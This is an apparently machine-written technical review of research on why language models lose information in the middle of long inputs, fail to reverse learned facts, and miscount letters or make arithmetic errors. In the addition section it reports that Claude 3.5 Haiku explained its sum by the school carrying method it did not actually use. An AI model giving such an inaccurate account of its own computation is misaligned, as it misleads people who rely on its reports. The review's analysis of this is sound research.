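Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply a similar model to networks after training. They identify three forces. The causal mask increases the influence of early tokens, while residual connections increase the influence of recent ones, as do positional encodings that favour nearby tokens. They describe layer $t$ as

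$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it is, $A^{(t)}$ moves information between tokens, and $\lambda_t$ is attention's share of the layer. In the four-token example, $\lambda_t$ was the same in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated it separately for each layer of a real model, then multiplied the layers together to predict how much each input token influences the next word.

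Their theory also explains why ten half-and-half layers remove the U. If the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit as layers are added, as it does for any fixed share above zero, all the influence ends up at the first token. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence.

The researchers compared predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. They expressed the error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. The average error was 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' attention-only theory, 0.60 for a version with $\lambda_t$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares.

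They also tested the theory by changing the strength of the attention part of the layers in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether the early or recent tokens would gain or lose influence. This is stronger evidence about causes than the close fit.

But Chowdhury does not claim that influence directly measures how well a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two for future work. A model could be much less sensitive to the middle of its input and still be sensitive enough to copy a name from there. The theories explain a pattern inside the model that resembles the failure, but none of these studies showed that the pattern causes the wrong answers.

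### Does the U-shape come from the training data?

The explanations conflict most clearly over the role of training. Chowdhury found raised influence at both ends of the input in an untrained model, whereas Wu and colleagues' networks showed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when the training data favoured both ends. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Wu and colleagues' theory and main experiments concern attention without residual connections, and Chowdhury's theory predicts no spike at the end of the input for such networks. The studies also used different measures, with Chowdhury measuring influence and Wu and colleagues measuring accuracy.

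Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, provide a harder case for the architectural view. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. These models have residual connections, so the averaging theory should apply to them before training. What they did afterwards depended on the task:

- Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly and tended to start with the first words.
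- Models that had to recall only the last few words, up to seven, did better on words nearer the end.
- When GPT-2 had to do both, its accuracy on the whole list formed a U. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but began its answers with words from either end.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U is an adaptation to two demands in the training data, one for information from anywhere and one for recent information. They also attribute part of the effect to architecture. On the whole-list task, T5, which reads its input in both directions, had no preference for the first words, while a recurrent network, which processes its input in order, had a strong one.

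They also disrupted layers containing attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning. This removed the advantage of the first words on the whole-list task but had no significant effect on recall of the last few. It also worsened the GPT-2 models' recall across the whole list, so attention sinks seem to support recall in general as well as the preference for the beginning.

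Chowdhury's strongest evidence that training does not remove the architectural bias comes from comparing Qwen2 before and after training. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. But the data explanation would also predict this increase if attending to the beginning and end helps a model predict ordinary text. The comparison therefore does not show why normal training failed to flatten the curve.

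*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows mathematically that the causal mask can increase the influence of early tokens and that residual connections can preserve an existing bias towards recent tokens. Neither effect guarantees a U-shape in every model, because the result also depends on the trained weights, the data and how the model turns its final state into an answer. The U-shape is therefore not inevitable in trained models, though the architecture may well make it likely.

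### Which models, and which remedies?

The theories predict that models with a causal mask should favour early tokens, and do so more than models that read in both directions. T5's results fit this, but Liu and colleagues had already found such a difference in 2023 by comparing outputs, and had suggested that reading in both directions might be the reason. The theories also don't explain Liu and colleagues' finding that Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, had a U-shaped curve on inputs longer than those in its training, so the same failure can evidently arise in more than one way.

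Wu and colleagues' prediction about network depth fits the Llama-2 results, since only the larger models, which have more layers, favoured the beginning of the input. The prediction is less helpful with recent models. DeepSeek-v3.2 has a causal mask and residual connections, like Llama-2, but its accuracy at finding facts was nearly the same wherever they appeared in the input. None of the theories gives a way to calculate from a model's design whether its accuracy will be flat, like DeepSeek-v3.2's, or U-shaped, like Claude-4.5-haiku's.

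The most clearly successful remedy was a change to the training data, made before these theories existed. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) started from the idea that normal training does not teach a model that any position may hold crucial information. It trained Mistral-7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model lost much less information in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Hunyuan-A13B. The model was initially worst at predicting answers between 30% and 80% of the way through the input, and extra training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness.

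Chowdhury argues that changing RoPE treats only a symptom and that developers should train models specifically to use the middle. The success of data-based remedies is consistent with the advice on training, but the evidence doesn't establish that changing RoPE treats only a symptom. RoPE made no difference before training, when attention was random, but Herasimchyk and colleagues show that positional encodings can shift influence towards recent tokens in trained models. Chowdhury also describes an earlier method that significantly improved the use of information in the middle by subtracting the purely positional part of a trained model's attention.

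The theories are more useful for predicting the side effects of a design change. Stronger positional decay, for example, should reduce the advantage of early tokens by shifting influence towards recent ones, but this would not necessarily help tokens in the middle. In Huan and Yuan's simulations, methods aimed directly at the imbalance each changed the quantity they were designed to control, but this did not always reduce the dip in influence. Someone writing a prompt doesn't need the theory, because the measurements alone suggest putting important material near the ends or repeating it.

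### An experiment to separate the accounts

The successful remedies show that training can reduce the failure, but they don't show what caused it, because researchers applied them to models that had already been through ordinary training. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one decoder-only transformer from the same random weights. Each copy would see the same amount of text and the same number of questions, but the position of the information needed for the answers would differ between copies.

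| Where the training data put the needed information | Prediction if the data shape the curve | Prediction if the architecture dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at both ends | U | U |
| Equally often everywhere | No U, though perhaps an advantage for the beginning | U |
| Mostly in the middle | Best in the middle | Middle still weak, or much slower to improve |

The researchers would measure both influence and accuracy at every position, before training and repeatedly during it. Wu and colleagues have already run a small version with attention-only networks, which learned to favour the middle when the data did and the networks had a positional encoding. The new experiment would need a model with residual connections and many layers, as well as long inputs, because Chowdhury's theory predicts the greatest difficulty under those conditions. The speed of learning would matter as well as the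 final result, because Chowdhury expects a model to learn more slowly from tokens that have little influence at the start of training.

Another intervention could test whether the influence curve causes the failure. Herasimchyk and colleagues can already change the influence of early and recent tokens by scaling the attention part of each layer. If researchers used this to flatten the curve in a trained model, accuracy in the middle should rise, provided the change did not damage the model in other ways. If it did not rise, or if accuracy became flat across positions during training while influence stayed U-shaped, the theories would have explained a real property of transformers but not the failure Liu and colleagues measured.

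## What explained the reversal curse?

A model has the reversal curse if it learns "A is B" in training but cannot give A when asked about B. The wrong answers follow directly from word order in the training data, so theories of this failure are easier to test than theories of "lost in the middle". Researchers have also found several remedies and studied what they change inside a model.

### The original experiments

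In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues invented celebrities that no model could have read about, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in case this taught the model that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked the model about the facts it had seen in only one order.

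| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help, and Llama models failed in the same way.

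A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in its training data. Training may also have led GPT-4 to withhold personal information, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

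The curse affects recall from training, not reasoning about text in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and asked for its reverse, GPT-3 models of every size got at least 96% right. Attention can draw on both names when both are in the prompt, but to recall a fact from training, the model has to produce one name from its weights given only the other. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also concludes from controlled experiments that the failure comes from word order in training, not from misunderstanding inverse relations. Showing the model facts in both orders largely removed the failure.

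### Why next-word training works in one direction

A standard language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband". To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model must predict "Alice" from "Bob", which training on that sentence never rewards. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it would make sense for the model to store information about Alice with Bob too, but each training step improves only the current prediction.

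In principle, the model could still find the answer from what it has learned. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, express this with Bayes' rule, which here gives

$$\hat{A} = \arg\max_A P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

The model would calculate how likely "Bob" is to follow the name of each person $A$ it has learned about, then weight that probability by how common $A$'s name is. But ordinary text generation does not include such a search, and with long texts there are far too many candidates.

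Changing the training objective reduces the curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model trained with a different objective from Llama's, recovered about 80% of descriptions when given the names, while Llama recovered none. The two models also differ in other ways, so a better test is to change the objective for one model. A new fine-tuning method that did this raised Llama's accuracy on the same task by about 70 points. Other researchers have extended the argument about training objectives to other failures.

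### The missing weights

Two proofs show how one-way training leaves a gap in a model's weights. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses a one-layer transformer. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A, so the model becomes almost certain of the forward answer but does no better than guessing in reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a similar result for a one-layer model whose weights have a more realistic structure. For a question about person $s$ and relation $r$, their model gives each possible answer $y$ the score

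$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac12 W_{y,s} + \tfrac12 W_{y,r}$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights.

In this example, the two relations are "husband" and "wife", and the training data contain only the facts that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. The numbers below are made up but follow the pattern in the proof. Each column shows how much a word in the question adds to the score of each answer, before halving.

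| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" | "wife" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Dan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

For "Alice's husband", Bob scores $\tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(2) = 2$, Dan scores 1 and the two women score −1, so the model answers correctly. For "Bob's wife", Alice and Carol tie at $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(2) = 1$, and the men score −1. The word "wife" narrows the answer to the two women, but nothing in the table links Bob to Alice rather than Carol. That link would have to be in the block where the columns for Bob and Dan meet the rows for Alice and Carol, which contains only zeros because the training questions were never about Bob or Dan. The tie matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one.

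Ma and colleagues then prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" can break the tie, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom. These sentences require a positive weight from each name to itself. Among the weights that fit the data, training in this model favours those with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values, a rough measure of its complexity). With the added sentences, those weights link Bob more strongly to Alice than to Carol. If the weight from Bob to Alice rose to 1 and the weight from Bob to Carol stayed at 0, "Bob's wife" would give Alice a score of 1.5 and Carol a score of 1. So even a one-layer transformer trained to predict the next word can avoid the curse.

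### From one layer to a real model

Ma and colleagues' proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model gives the person and the relation equal attention, and that training never changes this. It also assumes that each name is a single symbol with nothing in common with any other name, and that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband". In a one-layer model that met these conditions, the trained weights matched the theory.

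The researchers also tried the remedy on Llama-3.2-1B, a small but real language model, using 100 made-up couples. Training on the forward facts alone gave 0% accuracy in reverse. The remedy raised this to about 50%, but only after the researchers replaced sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which came from the proof, with ones like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. With the simpler sentences, the model learned to copy the name in the question, so it answered about 60% of the test questions by saying, in effect, that Bob's wife is Bob.

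Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The proof cannot explain this drop because it treats every name as one symbol. The proof led the researchers to a useful remedy, but it did not predict which version of it would work in a real model or for which names.

### Binding names to people

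Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose an explanation in which the way names are represented matters. They gave transformers a separate symbol for each person instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw many facts in both orders, and had to reverse others they had seen in only one. Models with 1 to 18 layers had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. When each person had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%.

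The standard training objective alone therefore does not explain the curse. These models also learned by predicting what comes next, and they had seen the test facts in only one order. When each person was represented by a single symbol, the models could learn from the other facts how to reverse a relation and apply this to new people.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names prevent this. One is that a transformer represents the same person inconsistently. It forms a representation of Bob in its lower layers when it reads his name and another in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and nothing ensures that the two match. The other is that people with similar names become entangled during training. Suppose the names of persons $a$ and $b$ activate a layer's hidden units with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the representation of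 $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\bigl[(\alpha\cdot\alpha)\,g_a + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\,g_b\bigr]$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the model's error with respect to the two representations. The first term is the change that learning about $a$ requires. The second is a side effect of learning about $b$, and it grows as the two names activate more of the same units.

To test this, they built a model that predicts a representation of the next person instead of the person's name. It uses the same kind of representation for a question's subject and its answer, which should reduce the inconsistency. The model could reverse facts, but it did worse when it had more layers and when more people shared a first or last name. In deeper models, performance fell to nearly zero when 20 people shared each name. Layers that keep different names apart improved this model's results but did not help a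 standard transformer.

These results support both explanations, since reducing each problem had the expected effect. But Wang and Sun call the explanations conjectures. Their design requires researchers to specify where in the network a person's representation should form, and the special layers rely on every name referring to a different person. The experiments show that solving these problems makes reversal possible in a small artificial world, but they don't establish that the same problems cause the failure in large models.

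### One stored fact or two?

A model that can answer in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or it might have stored each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of each possibility in models trained with bidirectional objectives. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Gemma-3 4B reads only from left to right, so the researchers first showed it a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, then trained it to predict the full sentence.

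All three datasets below included many facts in both orders, but the test facts appeared only in the forward order. The final column gives the results when the researchers never hid A, the name the reverse question asks for. For the symbols, they trained both kinds of model from scratch.

| Dataset | Ordinary next-word training | Filling in hidden words | Next-word training with a masked copy | Either method, with A never hidden |
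|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The new objectives clearly raised the scores, but only when the model had practised predicting A from B, which is nearly the same task as answering the reverse question.

The training task and the test still differ in word order, so the model has to generalise a little. The missing name comes before B in "___ is B" and after it in "B is ___". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can transfer what it learns from one word order to the other. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks, in any order. In a one-layer version, B adds $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$ to the score of A, where $Y_{A,B}$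 is the stored link from B to A and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much attention the blank at position $i$ gives to B at position $j$. Filling in "___ is B" strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same link when the blank comes after B. But the link from A to B is a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$, so in this theory too, the model stores the two directions separately. The proof covers only one layer and relies on assumptions about attention, though two large diffusion models showed patterns consistent with the theory.

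Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the MLP activations in their models just before each model gave the missing name. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. If a model used one stored fact for both directions, these activations should have been more alike than the activations for two unrelated facts.

The model might still have a standard way of getting from one direction to the other. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activation for the reversed fact from the activation for the original, then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between the original and other facts. The probe could not separate reversals from unrelated facts in Gemma, and mostly could not separate them from other facts about the same subject in BERT. The researchers conclude that both remedies probably add a second entry for the reverse direction.

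The evidence for two entries is suggestive but not strong. The two activations lead to different names, so some distance between them would be normal even if they came from one stored fact. The probe could find only linear patterns. The two analyses also give different answers about which model groups facts more by subject. The models differ in size and design as well as training. Most importantly, the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the study does not meet the causal condition that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic analysis.

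A better test would be to change the stored link from A to B and see whether the reverse answer also changes. Such experiments on other models suggest that the two directions are stored separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how editing a fact in a standard language model can change the forward answer without changing the reverse answer. Diffusion models can have the same problem after an edit, even though they read in both directions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) similarly reports that language models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task.

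### A higher score without the inference

Ordinary next-word training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model to predict A from B, so the model has to infer "B is A" to pass the reversal test. Once training includes predicting A from B, the test mostly measures recall. The rise from near 0% to 86.4% on fictional celebrities therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to make the inference.

If the two directions of a fact are separate, correcting one can leave the other out of date. A model that later learns a new fact through ordinary next-word training may again be unable to reverse it.

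The clearest evidence against the higher scores came from changing the training and scoring the outputs again, without looking inside the model. But the researchers needed to understand what the training rewarded to know to stop hiding A. Examining the activations added evidence about how the models store facts, which the reversal scores could not provide.

Remedies that change the training data also supply the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversal tasks. They argue that collecting more text would not be enough, because most facts are rare even in a huge collection and may never appear in the other order.

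### The curse in current models

Recent models still do worse on real facts in reverse, but the gap is much smaller than in the original experiment. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. For each model, they counted only facts that it could complete when given the original text leading up to the answer. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in Wikipedia's order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced its gap from 9 points to 2. The gap may be small partly because well-known facts often appear in both orders in the training data.

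Repetition in ordinary text can also hide the curse. Nwadike and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Starting from 264, the model could continue to 79 and then to 155, so it recovered the number before 264 while predicting only forwards. A repeated title or phrase can lead a model back to an earlier part of a text in the same way.

Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones in multiple-choice tests. They concluded that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) likewise warns that a model may have learned a fact even if it can't produce it in answer to one kind of question. But multiple-choice results don't show that the reverse link exists, because a model that has the possible answers in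 its prompt may be able to check each one using only the forward link.

The failure is still severe for new facts learned in one order. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. The model could not give the names from the descriptions, even with 16 attempts. After they trained it to reason before answering, it found some of the names by listing celebrities it recalled and checking their descriptions. When looking for a free-diver, for example, it ruled out an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. This is a partial version of the search in the formula above, and it uses only forward recall. The search fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description wrongly. Accuracy stayed well below what the same model achieved with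 all the facts in its prompt.

Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning result has held from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it came from scoring outputs rather than examining the models' internals. Unlike most benchmark results, it comes with a description of what the model saw in training, so researchers can recreate the same conditions in a new model. GPT-4's 33% accuracy at naming celebrities from their parents was measured without that control and is a poor guide to how a later model would do.

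## What has tracing computation shown about arithmetic, counting and factual errors?

The explanations of "lost in the middle" and the reversal curse start from how a model is built or trained. Researchers can also start from a single answer and trace it back to the components that produced it. They have done this for sums, comparisons of decimals, counting and invented facts. Such an explanation is most useful if it helps researchers predict which other inputs will go wrong or repair the model, since otherwise it may only redescribe a known error.

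### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features affect each other and the answer, removed the weak links and labelled the remaining features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so they then changed the same features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

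When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and indicate a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicates a total ending in 5, much as a person recalls 6 + 9 = 15 from memory. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it computed an answer.

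This account suggests looking for answers that are wrong by exactly ten. If the rough path put the total near 88, the answer would be 85, the closest number ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues traced a correct sum and did not test this.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active on a very different input, when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as predicted, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The finding therefore holds for new inputs to this model, though it explains how the model succeeds, not why it fails.

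### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They used patching to find the circuit for sums with two numbers, then replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values. To measure how much of the model's performance the circuit $c$ preserved, they calculated

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

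where $NL$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced by its average. $F$ was 0.96 on average.

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers did most of the computation. Each responds to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others may fire because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules instead of one general method. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on others.

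The explanation of wrong answers is much weaker. The researchers compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More rules applied to the sums it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. In those cases, the rules added slightly less to the right answer's score. That is close to restating the error, since a model gives a wrong answer when the right one does not have the highest score. It does not help predict which sums will fail. The study also did not produce a repair, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture.

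Other researchers describe addition geometrically. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a "Clock" method. On a clock face with ten hours, moving nine hours on from 6 leads to 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations for both numbers and months. These accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that fires for every total ending in 5 could be part of a circular representation. But they too mainly explain how a model gets sums right.

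### Predicting which sums will fail

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the clearest prediction of new errors. A language model writes the digits of a sum from left to right, the opposite of the order in which people add. In 147 + 255 = 402, it must write the 4 before the 0 and the 2. To get the 4 right, it must account for the carry from 7 + 5, which raises the middle digits' total from 9 to 10 and so produces a second carry.

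Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, at the moment when the models chose the first digit. The probes could read the next digit much better than the last, which they got right less than 24% of the time. So the researchers proposed that the models look only one digit ahead. If $t$ is the total of the two middle digits, this rule picks the carry at random from

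$$\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The two values are the same unless $t = 9$, when the model has to guess. The researchers tested this on five groups of 100 sums.

| Carry | Example | Total of middle digits | Is one digit of lookahead enough? | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
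| None | 231 + 124 | 5 | Yes | Usually right |
| From the last digits only | 236 + 125 | 5 | Yes | Usually right |
| From the middle digits | 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | Usually right |
| From the last digits through to the first | 246 + 155 | 9 | No | Often wrong |
| None, but the middle digits total 9 | 256 + 142 | 9 | No | Often wrong |

The last row is especially good evidence because those sums contain no carry and a person would find them easy. The rule also predicts lower accuracy on longer lists. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible middle totals leave it uncertain. Accuracy did fall as the researchers added more numbers.

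The overall accuracy figures are weaker evidence for the rule than they look. Baeumel and colleagues predict that the models will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because 18 of the 19 possible totals of the middle digits settle the carry, and the other, nine, leaves an even chance. Without a worked example, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the prediction treats all 19 totals as equally common, whereas ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to nine. For random sums, the rule therefore predicts about 95%. Mistral is close to that, but Gemma scores higher, so it probably gets some information from the last digits.

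Here, researchers formed a hypothesis by examining activations and tested it by scoring outputs on well-chosen sums. A later version of *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) adds an intervention on a circuit that detects carries from the next digit. The lookahead limit may not be one digit in every model, though. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found several attention heads that each handle carries of a different length, and attributed failures on long sums to the heads' lack of information about the whole sequence.

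A model that writes out its working or runs a program doesn't need to look ahead, so leading models can now avoid this error. The explanation is still useful because it shows that the error could return when a model has to give the total immediately and the middle digits add up to nine.

Knowing the whole mechanism could also rule out errors that random tests would miss. In 55555 + 44445, for example, a carry passes through every digit, which happens for only about one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit strings. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add and verified its entire method, including such edge cases. However, they had built the model so that it could be verified, and verifying addition inside a general chatbot is a very different task.

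### Why 9.11 came out larger than 9.8

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied a well-known mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model ranked 9.11 above 9.8 when the prompt had a "Q:" and "A:" layout, but answered correctly when the question was followed only by "Answer:". Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction caused the mistake. Copying from the successful run in layer 9 or 11 instead did not fix the mistake.

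This is good evidence that layer 10 affects the answer to this question, but Sandoval tried only four other pairs of numbers. The model answered correctly on three, including 8.7 and 8.12, which have the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. So it was not simply reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. It failed on 10.9 and 10.11, where the repair had no effect, so the repair worked for one of the two pairs that needed it. The 1,000 trials behind the main result add little, since Sandoval repeated the same prompt with randomness turned off.

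Sandoval also claims, more surprisingly, that the even-numbered heads compare numbers and that any eight of them are enough for the repair. This division would be strange, because a head's number is only a label in a transformer's design. The paper is also inconsistent, stating in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and showing in another that single even-numbered heads succeed. Even if the claim were right, the repair would have little practical value, because it uses activations from a run in which the model has already answered correctly. It also doesn't show whether a newer model would make the same mistake, which is quicker to check by asking that model the question.

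### What tokens explain about counting letters

The usual explanation for letter-counting errors is that models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A model receives "strawberry" as one or more tokens, so it can count the Rs only if it has learned how those tokens are spelled. This explains why the task is harder for a model than for a child, but not why a model fails when it has information about the spelling.

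In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1". Yet probes recovered the count from the activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they had not been trained on.

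To find out where the information was lost, they used the logit lens, which converts the activations in an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The last layers reduced the probability of the right count and raised that of the model's habitual answer, mainly through the final MLP. Larger models in the same families, with 7 to 9 billion weights, showed the same pattern as those with 2 to 3 billion, as did versions trained to follow instructions.

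Datta and colleagues' probes don't quite establish their conclusion that models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" might have predicted the number of Ps from general information about the word's spelling, even if the model hadn't counted them. In Qwen2.5-3B, the count was also harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the failure may come from the model not moving the information there. The study didn't test a repair, such as blocking the suppression to see whether the answers improve, which would help to settle this.

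A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the founders of an AI research lab, gives an anecdotal account of fixing a counting error with the lab's tool for inspecting neurons. The user reports that a Llama model said there were no Rs in "berry". The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those groups, the model correctly answered two. The user compares this to a fix for the mistake about 9.8 and 9.11. If the rupee explanation is right, the model should count letters more accurately when their plurals have no second meaning, and anyone could test that without the tool.

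*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that in November 2025 leading models counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly, but versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made mistakes on misspelled or made-up words. It also presents signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. The examples are hand-picked screenshots of models that have since been replaced, so they show only that a right answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence of an ability to count letters.

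Models that reason before answering can avoid the problem with tokens by spelling the word out first, but a remembered answer can still interfere. In a transcript in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model finds Rs at positions 3, 8 and 9, then repeatedly doubts its count because it "remembers" two, before answering three.

### Counting ten apples

Models also miscount whole words, which tokenization cannot explain. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, each a single token. Two Qwen models answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen model answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes could read the right number in almost every layer, and an MLP about nine tenths of the way through each failing model seemed to write the wrong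 number.

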